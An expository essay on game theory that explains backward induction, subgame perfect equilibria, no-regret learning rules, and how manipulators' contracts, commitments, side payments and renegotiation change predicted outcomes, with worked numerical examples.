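# Do learning agents reach subgame perfect equilibria when commitments and outside contracts are possible?

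## What does backward induction predict, and what does it mean to learn a game?

Game theory studies situations in which each player's outcome depends on what the others do. In many of these, players act in turn, as when a firm enters a market and the incumbent responds, or a buyer names a price and the seller accepts it or walks away. Backward induction is the standard way to predict the outcome of such games. It works from the last decision to the first, assuming that every player, at every point, picks whatever gives them the best outcome from there on. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE), which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965 and refined in 1975.

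A learning agent instead plays the game many times, tracks which actions earned high payoffs, and shifts towards them. Whether it reaches the outcome that backward induction predicts is partly a theoretical question, but the answer can also have financial consequences. An outsider who offers a player a binding contract (a promise of payments that depend on what players do and that cannot be withdrawn) needs to know how the player will respond, and backward induction is the usual way to predict this.

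### A game with two moves

An extensive-form game is laid out as a tree that shows who moves when, what they know when they move, and the players' payoffs at each ending. In this section's games, each player sees all earlier moves before moving.

The first example in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999) is a very small game tree that raises the whole problem. Player 1 moves first and can stop or continue. Stopping gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2, written (1, 2). If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses between "yield", which gives (2, 1), and "fight", which gives (0, 0). A newcomer deciding whether to enter a market faces roughly this tree if the incumbent can either share the market or start a ruinous price war.

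A strategy specifies a choice at every node where the player might have to move, whether or not play reaches it. So "fight" is a complete strategy for player 2 even in a round where player 1 stops. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, count strategies in a six-move version of the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue. Each player has three nodes and therefore eight strategies, but only four can be distinguished by how the game is played, because a player who stops at the first node never reaches the second. Those four are enough for finding Nash equilibria, but finding an SPE requires all eight.

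With every strategy listed, the two-move tree becomes a table:

| | Player 2 would yield | Player 2 would fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 continues** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, $u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$, where $s_{-i}$ denotes the other players' strategies. Continue-and-yield is an equilibrium because player 1 would drop from 2 to 1 by stopping, and player 2 from 1 to 0 by fighting. Stop-and-fight is also an equilibrium because player 1 would drop from 1 to 0 by continuing, and player 2 gets 2 either way. The other two strategy pairs are not equilibria, since at least one player would gain by switching.

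The second equilibrium rests on a threat. Player 1 stops because player 2 would fight, and player 2 can afford to be the sort of player who would fight because the occasion never comes up. Put player 2 at the node, though, with player 1's move already made, and the choice is between 1 and 0. Player 2 would yield. (Player 2 does prefer the equilibrium with the threat, which pays 2 instead of 1, and so would gain from some way of making the threat binding.)

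Player 2's threat to fight can deter player 1 even if it isn't certain. If player 2 fights with probability $q$, player 1's expected payoff from continuing is $2(1-q)$, which is no better than the payoff from stopping when $q$ is at least one half. So every $q$ from one half to one gives a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 stops, and the observed play is the same in all of them.

### Working back from the end

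A subgame is the part of the tree from some node onwards, treated as its own game. The small tree has two subgames, the whole tree and the part that starts at player 2's node. A subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE) is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In player 2's subgame, the only equilibrium is to yield, so stop-and-fight is not an SPE.

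Hart's distinction between global and local best replies is useful for thinking about learners. A choice is a global best reply if no other choice does better in the whole game, and a local best reply if no other choice does better in the subgame that starts at the node in question. The two coincide at any node that play reaches. At an unreached node, every choice, including fighting, is a global best reply because none of them affects what anyone earns. Nash equilibrium requires only global best replies, while SPE also requires local ones.

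Backward induction finds these equilibria mechanically, and Apt and Simon write it as a short algorithm. The algorithm picks a node whose branches all lead straight to endings and selects the ending that is best for the player who moves there. It then writes that ending's payoffs at the node, deletes the branches, and repeats until only the first node is left. In the small tree, player 2 yields, so player 2's node becomes (2, 1). Player 1 gets 2 by continuing and 1 otherwise, so player 1 continues and the predicted payoffs are (2, 1).

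Ties are the only complication in backward induction. Apt and Simon prove that the algorithm, run with every possible way of breaking ties, produces exactly the set of SPEs, and that there is only one SPE if no player, when moving, is indifferent between any two endings that can still be reached. In their ultimatum game, player 1 demands a whole-number percentage of some good, from 0 to 100, and player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. Nash equilibrium predicts almost nothing here, because any division can occur in an equilibrium where player 2 accepts it and would have rejected any larger demand. Backward induction leaves two SPEs, because player 2 gets nothing from a demand of 100 whether they accept or reject it. In one, player 1 demands 100 and player 2 accepts everything. In the other, player 1 demands 99 and player 2 accepts everything except 100.

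### What a learner gets to see

Backward induction is done before anyone moves, whereas a learner plays first and adjusts afterwards. What it learns therefore depends heavily on what it can observe.

In Fudenberg and He's (2026) *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, agents from large populations play a game tree repeatedly with new partners. Each agent picks a full plan, then sees only the moves and ending of its own match. Agents face the same limitation in Yorulmaz and Başar's (2026) *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, where the ending does not show what opponents would have done at points that a different strategy might have reached. A player 1 who stops sees the payoffs (1, 2) but not whether player 2 would have yielded. Player 1 can find out only by continuing, at the risk of getting 0.

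Whether that experiment is worth running depends on how much the agent cares about later rounds. Fudenberg and He prove that as agents become more patient and longer-lived, at any relative rates, steady-state play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Their proof requires that the agents' initial beliefs leave enough room for every possibility and don't link behaviour at different nodes too tightly. This is a strong result for agents who see so little, but the equilibrium need not be an SPE, so we can't conclude from it alone which of the small tree's two equilibria the agents will approach.

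Many learning rules assume richer feedback than this. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, distinguish the full-information setting, in which the learner sees after each round what result every action would have had, from the partial-information setting, in which it sees only the result of the action it took. Their example of partial information is a commuter who learns how long today's route took but not how long the others would have taken.

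### Regret

The usual measure of how well a learner is doing is regret: the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed strategy would have earned over the same rounds. Write $u_t(s)$ for what strategy $s$ would have paid in round $t$, given what the others did in that round, and $s_t$ for the strategy the learner used. After $T$ rounds its regret is

$$R_T = \max_s \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(s) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(s_t).$$

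Suppose player 1 stops in ten consecutive rounds, and player 2 would have yielded in seven of them and fought in three. Player 1 earned 10 but would have earned 14 by continuing every time, so its regret is 4, or 0.4 per round. Player 1 can't know this unless someone reveals player 2's plans. Player 2's regret is zero, because it earned 2 each round and neither of its strategies would have earned more.

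A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the others do. Regret here compares the learner with one *fixed* strategy. Blum and Mansour show that no learner can guarantee the same against the best choice in each separate round. Over $T$ rounds, an adversary can make a learner with $N$ actions lose at least $T(1-1/N)$ more than those choices would, when the worst possible loss per round is 1. They also show that the learner has to randomise, because for any deterministic rule there is a sequence of rounds in which the rule loses every time, while some fixed action loses at most one time in $N$.

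When all players have low regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium but not, in general, a Nash equilibrium. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, gives this standard result. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over all players' choices jointly, such that no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed strategy instead. Low regret therefore guarantees something about players' earnings but constrains their behaviour fairly loosely. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but so are many other distributions, including some that put weight on strategies that are strictly worse than some alternative no matter what the others do.

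### Two learning rules, one step each

Multiplicative weights is the best-known no-regret rule. Each strategy starts with a weight of 1, and the learner picks strategies with probability proportional to their weights. After each round it updates every weight, which in the form that Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, use means

$$w_i^{(t+1)} = w_i^{(t)}\,(1 + \eta\, m_i^{(t)}),$$

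where $m_i^{(t)}$ is what strategy $i$ paid, or would have paid, in that round, and $\eta$ is a learning rate of at most one half. Note the "would have paid": this is a full-information rule.

In one example, player 1 starts with equal weights on stopping and continuing, and player 2 yields with probability 3/4. Stopping pays 1 and continuing pays 1.5 on average. The rule's usual guarantee requires payoffs between −1 and 1, so the update uses half of each, 0.5 and 0.75. With $\eta = 0.2$, the new weights are 1.10 for stopping and 1.15 for continuing. The probability of continuing rises from 0.500 to 1.15/2.25, or about 0.511.

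The guarantee comes from *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey by Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012). With $n$ strategies and payoffs in that range, the learner's expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\eta T + (\ln n)/\eta$ against any opponent. Raising the learning rate $\eta$ increases the first term and reduces the second. The bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{(\ln n)/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T \ln n}$. With two strategies, the bound per round falls slowly, from about 0.17 after 100 rounds to 0.017 after 10,000.

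The second rule comes from evolutionary biology. Under the replicator dynamics a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Ay)_i - x^{\top} A y\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$, $A$ is the table of payoffs and $y$ is the mix of strategies on the other side. The shares can be the fractions of a population or the probabilities of a single player. For the small tree, let $x$ be the probability that player 1 continues and $y$ the probability that player 2 would yield. The equations reduce to

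$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)\,x.$$

At the same starting point as before, $x = 1/2$ and $y = 3/4$, continuing earns 1.5, while the average payoff is 1.25. So $x$ grows at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, and $y$ grows at about 0.094.

The replicator equation is the continuous limit of the multiplicative-weights rule. If $\bar{m}$ is the average payoff under the current probabilities, one multiplicative-weights step changes the probability of strategy $i$ by $\eta\, x_i (m_i - \bar{m})/(1 + \eta \bar{m})$. In the example, this is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.125 / 1.125$, the same 0.011 as above. Dividing the change by $\eta$ and letting $\eta$ shrink to zero gives the replicator equation. Ramírez and colleagues use both rules because of this relationship.

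The equation for $y$ has a factor of $x$, so player 2 shifts towards yielding more slowly the less often player 1 continues, and does not shift at all if player 1 always stops. Richer feedback would not help in that case, because player 2 would learn only that both of its strategies gave a payoff of 2.

### Strategies, moves and reasoning ahead

Both rules, as set out here, weigh whole strategies, which quickly becomes unwieldy. The responder in the ultimatum game has two moves at each of 101 nodes, for a total of 202 moves but $2^{101}$ strategies, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$.

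A player can instead learn a value for each move. In Jehiel and Samet's *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, a player assigns a number to every move and, at each turn, chooses the move with the highest number. After the game, it changes the number for each move it made to the payoff it received. With this simple rule, a player who has a winning strategy in a win-or-lose game can almost surely secure a win in repeated play. With more than two possible payoffs, the player needs a more elaborate procedure, and the small tree suggests why. Suppose player 1 initially values continuing at 1.5 and stopping at 1. It continues, player 2 happens to fight, and the value of continuing falls to 0. Player 1 then stops in every later round, so the value of continuing stays at 0 even if player 2 would have yielded every time.

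The two kinds of learner also treat player 2's payoff differently when player 1 stops. A learner that evaluates whole strategies credits the payoff of 2 to "fight", "yield" or both, although neither affected it. A learner that evaluates individual moves leaves its estimates of both moves unchanged, because player 2 made no move.

Reasoning through the tree before play is a third process. It requires no experience, but player 1 has to know player 2's payoffs and expect player 2 to act on them. In longer trees, players also need expectations about each other's expectations. Apt and Simon present a 1995 theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann that makes this requirement precise for games without ties. If every player is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, then play reaches the backward-induction outcome. Under these conditions, player 1 continues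 in the very first round. A learner can do without this knowledge and use only its own payoffs.

SPE constrains what players would do at every node, including those that play never reaches. A learner gets experience only from the nodes that play reaches, so it may never find out that its choice at an unreached node is bad.

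## How can an outsider's contract or a player's commitment change the predicted outcome?

In the two-move tree, player 2 would like player 1 to expect a fight. Backward induction rules out that expectation, because player 2 would yield once player 1 had continued. Suppose player 2 signs a contract beforehand to pay a third party 2 if player 2 yields. Yielding is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 and fighting is still worth 0, so player 2 would fight. Player 1 anticipates this and stops. Player 2 gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay the third party.

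The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that players can gain by binding themselves. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, also credit him with showing that a contract with a third party can bind them. This is consistent with backward induction, because the contract changes the payoffs and backward induction gives a different answer for the new game. We assume from here on that all players are rational, know each other's payoffs and expect each other to be rational.

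### A fee for leaving the game alone

An outsider can also use the same device against a player. Ramírez and colleagues show how in a game where Row picks T or B and Column picks L or R. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **B** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

B gives Row one more than T whatever Column does, so Row plays B, and Column's best reply to B is R. The only Nash equilibrium gives each of them 10. (In one interpretation, Row supplies an unhealthy product and chooses between low and high production, while Column stands for the buyers.)

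Now a manipulator, someone who offers binding contracts to profit from how they change play, approaches Row. Row must either pay the manipulator 3 or refuse. If Row refuses, the manipulator pays Row 2 whenever Row plays T. Column sees Row's answer before Row and Column play.

If Row pays, Row's payoffs all fall by 3 and nothing else changes. Row still plays B and Column still plays R, so Row gets 7, Column 10 and the manipulator 3. If Row refuses, the game becomes:

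| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 14 | 11, 13 |
| **B** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

T is now better for Row by one, whatever Column does. Column's best reply to T is L, so Row gets 6, Column gets 14, and the manipulator loses 2. Row would get 7 by paying, so it pays.

Without the offer, Row would have got 10. The promised 2 hurts Row because it changes what Column expects. Row could still get 10 by refusing the offer and playing B as before, but only if Column expected B, and Column knows that T now gives Row more.

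To generalise, let $a$ stand for Row's payoffs and $b$ for Column's, with 1 for T or L and 2 for B or R, so that $a_{12}$ is what Row gets from T and R. Let $c_1$ be the fee and $c_2$ the threatened payment. Given a game whose equilibrium is B and R, the offer works if

$$a_{12}+c_2>a_{22}, \qquad a_{11}+c_2\ge a_{21}, \qquad b_{11}>b_{12}, \qquad a_{22}-c_1>a_{11}+c_2.$$

The first two conditions make T the better choice for Row after a refusal. The third makes Column answer T with L, and the last makes Row prefer paying the fee. With the numbers above, the first condition is $9+c_2>10$, so the threatened payment $c_2$ must exceed 1. Ramírez and colleagues write at one point that any positive payment would be enough, but this contradicts their own condition. The last condition is $10-c_1>4+c_2$, so the fee $c_1$ must be below $6-c_2$.

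The manipulator could have charged almost 4 with a threatened payment of 2. A payment just above 1 would have allowed a fee of almost 5, the most that any offer of this kind can extract. A smaller payment lets the manipulator charge more because it leaves Row worse off after a refusal, and it also costs the manipulator less if Row refuses anyway.

Column could make the same offer with less risk than an outsider. Column would get 10 + 3 = 13 if Row paid and 14 − 2 = 12 if Row refused, both better than 10. An outsider would gain 3 if Row paid but lose 2 if Row refused, so the outsider relies more on Row reasoning backwards, which a learning agent may not do.

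### Row's defences, and a second manipulator

Row can respond with a contract too. In the version that Ramírez and colleagues analyse, Row announces to Column that Row will refuse the manipulator's offer and then pay Column 2 for playing R. The game after a refusal is then:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 14 | 9, 15 |
| **B** | 5, 6 | 8, 12 |

Row still prefers T, and Column now prefers R in both rows. Row gets 9, which is more than the 7 from paying the fee, so Row refuses to pay and the manipulator loses 2. Row's payment to Column, $d$, must exceed the 1 that Column gives up by answering T with R. It must also leave Row better off than paying the fee would, so $9+2-d>7$, or $d<4$. (The condition Ramírez and colleagues print for Row omits the 2 that Row collects from the manipulator.) If $d$ is only just above 1, Row gets almost 10.

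An even simpler defence, much closer to Schelling's original idea, is for Row to promise to pay 2 to Column if Row plays *T*. After a refusal, *T* is then worth 4 or 9 to Row, and *B* is worth 5 or 10. Row plays *B*, Column plays *R*, both get 10, and nobody pays anything.

The manipulator can also be manipulated. Suppose a second manipulator demands 2 from the first and threatens, if the first doesn't pay, to give Column an extra 2 for playing R after Row refuses the original offer. Column would then answer T with R, and Row would get 11 by refusing. Row would therefore refuse, and the first manipulator would lose 2. Paying is better for the first manipulator because it leaves a gain of 3 − 2 = 1.

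The second manipulator could have asked for more. The first must choose between losing 2 and earning 3 minus the demand, so it would accept any demand below 5, even though it collects only 3 from Row. The second manipulator can demand this much because it arrives after the first offer has become irrevocable but before Row has answered. Anyone who expected a second manipulator would not make the first offer.

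### Selling contracts to players

An outside contract can benefit the players instead of extorting them. *Game Mining* (Bono and Wolpert, 2024) describes an outsider, the "game miner", who sells players such contracts. In its first example, two phone makers, Anonymous and Brandname, simultaneously choose high or low output. Payoffs are in millions of dollars, with Anonymous's first.

| | Brandname: high | Brandname: low |
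|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous: high** | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| **Anonymous: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the original game, high output is always better for Anonymous, so both firms choose it. An outside miner then offers Anonymous a contract. Anonymous pays $1.5 million up front and gets back an amount that depends on the outcome: nothing if both firms choose high output, $1.01 million if only Anonymous does, $1.5 million if only Brandname does, and $2 million if neither does. In the only equilibrium of the new game, Anonymous chooses high output with probability 2/3 and Brandname almost always chooses low. Anonymous averages about $1.5 million instead of $1 million, and the miner makes roughly $160,000. Brandname earns about $167,000 less than in the original game.

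The 2/3 comes from Brandname's payoffs. If Anonymous chooses high output with probability $p$, Brandname expects $0.5p$ from high output and $1-p$ from low, which are equal at $p=2/3$. Anonymous wants to produce as much as possible without provoking Brandname into doing the same. The contract lets Anonymous credibly promise this restraint, which it could not do before.

Bono and Wolpert prove that a player and a miner together can earn at most

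$$M_A=\max_{\sigma_A,\sigma_B}\; u_A(\sigma_A,\sigma_B)\quad\text{where } \sigma_B \text{ is a best reply to } \sigma_A.$$

This is what player A would earn in the Stackelberg outcome, in which A commits to a strategy first and B plays a best response. For Anonymous it is 5/3. So if B has a strictly dominant strategy, no contract with A alone can benefit both A and the miner, because the contract doesn't change B's payoffs and therefore doesn't change B's behaviour.

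In the Row and Column game, the bound is 10 for each player. Row's best commitment is B, and Row still plays B if Column commits to L or R. A miner therefore has nothing to sell to either player alone, and the manipulator's 3 comes entirely from the threat.

Contracts with both players at once are more dangerous. In another of Bono and Wolpert's examples, two players would each get 3 without contracts. The miner offers each a contract, and the resulting payoffs depend on who accepts:

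| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 2.01, 2.01 | 5, 2 |
| **A rejects** | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

Accepting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both accept and both end up worse off. The miner has deliberately created a prisoner's dilemma. If only one player accepted, the miner would owe that player 3, but this never happens. When both accept, the contracts move play to an outcome worth 5 to each player before fees, and the miner takes 2.99 from each, or 5.98 in all.

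The miner can't do much better than that. With contracts that each player wants to accept regardless, the miner's profit is at most the largest total payoff in the game minus the lowest payoff each player can be held to while responding optimally. Here that is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6.

Bono and Wolpert ask why there are no game-mining firms if game mining is so profitable in theory, but they leave the question open. The possible explanations they offer include calculations that are too difficult, too little time before play, legal barriers and poor information about the players' payoffs.

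### What it costs to induce an outcome

Some outsiders want a particular outcome rather than a fee. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) ask how much such an outsider must actually pay if it can only promise the players money, and can't charge them or change the rules. They assume only that no player uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

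In one example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent who uses a provider alone gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and sharing halves these values. The outsider wants the agents to choose different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 the same if both choose the slow one. Fast is now the dominant choice for agent 1 and slow for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

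For a single outcome $z$ in a finite game where everyone has at least two strategies, the price is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i,z_{-i})-u_i(z)\big],$$

the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. At a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by deviating, so a trusted outsider can guarantee any Nash equilibrium for free.

In the Row and Column game, keeping the existing equilibrium costs the manipulator nothing. Inducing T and L costs 1, because Row would gain 1 by switching to B and Column would gain nothing by switching to R. Inducing T and R costs 2, and inducing B and L costs 4. The manipulator in effect threatened to induce T and L, so the threatened payment had to exceed 1.

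This works only if the players believe that the outsider would make payments that they will never actually receive. Finding the cheapest set of promises can also be hard. The formula handles a single outcome easily, but Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the problem is NP-hard when the outsider would accept any outcome from a given set, so no known method solves every case quickly as games grow.

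### Side payments among the players

Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain freely will agree on an efficient outcome. Players who can write contracts might therefore be expected to use them to reach the outcome with the largest total payoff. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) tests this idea in a theoretical model where the players simultaneously announce binding payments to each other that depend on what everyone does, and then play the game.

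The main example is a public good to which two people can each contribute at a personal cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3, so each person gets 2 if both contribute. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other person gets 4. Without side payments, nobody contributes.

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contribute, but these promises are not an equilibrium. Given the other's promise, one player does better by offering slightly more than 1 for each contribution, no matter who makes it. The player making this offer then no longer gains from contributing, and the other contributes alone. The deviator gets almost 3 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

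A player's "solo payoff" is the most they could secure if they alone could promise payments. Jackson and Wilkie show that in two-player games, an equilibrium of the original game survives the introduction of side payments if and only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. This is because either player can cancel the other's promises by announcing equal payments in return, and then add the promises they would have made alone. In the public-good game, both solo payoffs are 3 but the players' total payoff never exceeds 4, so no equilibrium of the original game survives.

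The Row and Column equilibrium also fails this test, because Column can promise Row a little over 1 for playing T, which makes T dominant. Column then plays L and earns almost 13 instead of 10. The total falls from 20 to 18 and Row's payoff drops to about 5, so even a straightforward reward can leave its recipient worse off.

This result covers only one way of making contracts. *Alternate contracts for side payments* shows that efficient equilibria of a certain type survive more readily when two players take turns making offers. Jackson and Wilkie's own results are also more favourable with three or more players. Still, their results undermine the idea that binding contracts alone are enough for efficiency, since their players have full information and can contract at no cost.

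### What the other players have to see

A commitment changes other players' behaviour only if they know about it. Suppose Column can't see whether Row paid the manipulator. Refusing and playing T then gives Row 6 against L and 11 against R, more than any other plan in either case. So Row refuses, Column plays L, and the manipulator loses 2. The manipulator's profit depends on Column seeing Row's answer, even though Column isn't a party to the contract.

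Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose Column receives a report of Row's answer that is wrong 1% of the time. If Column is certain that Row will pay, Column treats any report of a refusal as an error and plays R anyway. Row would then do better to refuse and collect 11, so there is no equilibrium in which Row is certain to pay.

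Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Similarly, with a 1% error rate here, there is an equilibrium in which Row pays about 96% of the time and Column answers a report of refusal with R about 18% of the time. The manipulator's average payoff is about 2.8, close to the original 3. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove more generally that, except in games with special payoffs, at least one SPE outcome of the noiseless game is approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small.

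But the equilibrium in which Row refuses for certain also exists, and the theorems don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an experiment on four versions of a game like Bagwell's, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

Like noise, the cost of observing an action can undermine commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were invisible. A follower who already feels sure of what the leader did has no reason to pay to check. But the paper also finds that commitment regains its value when players are somewhat less than fully rational.

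### Tearing up the contract

The contract in the two-move tree made player 2 fight by attaching a penalty of 2 to yielding. But once player 1 has continued, player 2 and the third party can both gain by cancelling it. Player 2 could then yield for a payoff of 1 and share it with the third party, whereas fighting gives neither of them anything. If player 1 expects this, the contract does not deter player 1 from continuing. Gerratana and Koçkesen explain that when the parties can renegotiate without friction, only the SPE outcomes of the original game remain.

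The manipulator has the same problem. After Row refuses, Row would get 6 and the manipulator −2, a total of 4. If they cancel the contract and Column sees this, the total is 10. To split the gain of 6 equally, Row would pay the manipulator 1 for the cancellation and keep 9. Row would then refuse to pay 3 in the first place. So the manipulator needs a contract that cannot be cancelled even if both parties agree. Ramírez and colleagues suggest depositing the money with a notary or in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that executes automatically, but the terms would also have to rule out cancellation by mutual consent.

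Gerratana and Koçkesen find that a contract can sometimes survive renegotiation because one party can't see how the game was played. In their bargaining example, player 1 makes a low or a generous offer. Player 2 gets 1 from accepting the low offer, 3 from accepting the generous one and 0 from rejecting the low one. Before play, player 2 signs a contract to pay a third party 1 less after a rejection than after an acceptance. This makes player 2 indifferent between accepting and rejecting a low offer, and so willing to reject it. After a low offer, both parties could gain by renegotiating the contract. But a third party who can't see the offer can't rule out that it was generous and that player 2 is proposing new terms simply to pay less. The third party therefore refuses to renegotiate, player 2 remains willing to reject a low offer, and player 1 makes the generous one.

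A contract with a third party does not always change the predicted outcome. In one example, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, only the subgame perfect equilibrium outcome survives renegotiation, even when the third party can't see the first move.

### Who commits last

Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, describe a trade-off between committing early, which forces the opponent to respond, and waiting, which lets a player respond to what the opponent has done.

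Waiting to offer a contract can be very valuable. Row's promise to pay Column 2 for playing T defeats the manipulator's offer if Row makes it after that offer. If Row makes the promise first, the manipulator can threaten a payment just above 3 instead of just above 1. T becomes attractive again, and Row would once more pay a fee of almost 5. The larger threat costs the manipulator nothing as long as Row gives in, so it is limited only by how much money the manipulator can credibly put up.

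A manipulator who has to go first could get around this by threatening to pay Row an amount equal to 2 plus whatever Row has promised to pay Column, if Row plays T. Any promise by Row to pay Column for playing T is then useless.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) study absolute commitments, which are irrevocable and can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Smart contracts make such commitments practical because their code is usually public and, once deployed, runs outside its creator's control.

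In one example, agent 2 has a coin and can give it to agent 1, who can then detonate a nuclear weapon that destroys them both. Backward induction predicts that agent 2 keeps the coin, because agent 1 would never carry out a threat to detonate the weapon. If agent 1 can deploy a program that detonates it unless agent 2 gives up the coin, agent 2 gives up the coin. But if agent 2 has already committed to keep the coin whatever program agent 1 deploys, the threat achieves nothing and agent 1 is better off not making it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other.

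Conditional commitments can also support cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe a standard example in which each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's source code. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two codes are identical and defects otherwise, neither can gain by switching to another program. More generally, conditional commitments can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could guarantee themselves if the others tried to punish them. These include efficient outcomes that Jackson and Wilkie's side payments can't support, but also many bad outcomes. The program in the example also defects if the other program differs by even one irrelevant character, though later work has developed programs that cooperate with a wider range of partners.

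Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if giving players absolute commitments, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game is trivially resilient if its subgame perfect equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. They also prove that a game resilient to commitments by a given number of players is resilient to commitments by fewer.

Games that look similar can differ in whether a player's commitment changes the outcome. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published escrow schemes that both hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One is resilient to such commitments, but in the other, the seller can deploy a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and the buyer loses their deposit.

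### How hard these outcomes are to compute

An efficient algorithm finds what an absolute commitment can achieve when there are two players who see every earlier move. It works up the tree, keeping track of the outcomes that the committing player can induce. Where the other player moves, the committing player can induce an outcome on one branch if they can threaten a worse outcome for the other player on another branch. In the two-move tree, player 2 can induce (1, 2) by threatening to fight, since player 1 prefers 1 to 0. Player 2 can also induce (2, 1) by promising to yield. Player 2 cannot induce (0, 0), because player 1 would rather stop. Player 2 picks (1, 2), so this tree is not resilient.

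Determining whether a single player's commitment would change the outcome is NP-hard even with three players and some hidden moves. With an unlimited number of players, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder. So someone designing a large system of smart contracts may have no practical way to check that it is safe from such commitments.

Similar limits apply when a leader commits both to a strategy and to payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, give an example that needs both:

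| | Leader: Top | Leader: Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower: Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower: Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower: Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In one example, Bottom is dominant for the leader, so the equilibrium is Bottom and Middle and the leader gets 0. Suppose the leader instead commits to playing Top a third of the time and to paying the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's three choices is then worth 2/3 to it. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by choosing Left, the leader averages 1/3. The leader needs both the commitment to a strategy and the payment to get more than 0.

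With two players, the leader can compute the best such commitment efficiently. With one leader and two or more followers who respond to each other, the problem is NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action and chooses only the payments. The leader can again compute the best commitment efficiently, for any number of players, if it can also commit to sending the followers signals that depend on the leader's action and coordinate their responses.

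## Why can learning settle on an outcome that backward induction rules out?

Backward induction rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Such a threat can still deter learners, because they may stop testing it before the other player learns not to carry it out. For example, in the two-move tree, player 1 can stop, for payoffs of (1, 2), or continue, after which player 2 either yields, for (2, 1), or fights, for (0, 0).

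Suppose player 2 usually fights at first. Player 1 then earns less by continuing than by stopping, so player 1 continues less often. But fighting hurts player 2 only in rounds where player 1 continues, so as those rounds become rarer, player 2's habit of fighting fades more slowly. Once player 1 has almost given up continuing, play hardly ever reaches player 2's node and the habit stops fading. If the habit is still strong at that point, player 1 has good reason to keep stopping.

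The outcome therefore depends on who learns faster. As before, let $x$ be the probability that player 1 continues and $y$ the probability that player 2 would yield. Dividing one of the tree's two replicator equations by the other reveals a quantity that stays constant throughout play:

$$\frac{y(1-y)}{1-x}.$$

If player 1 starts by continuing half the time and player 2 by yielding 10% of the time, this quantity is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. As $x$ falls towards 0, $y(1-y)$ approaches 0.18, so $y$ approaches 0.24. Player 1 ends up always stopping, and player 2 would still fight 76% of the time if player 1 continued.

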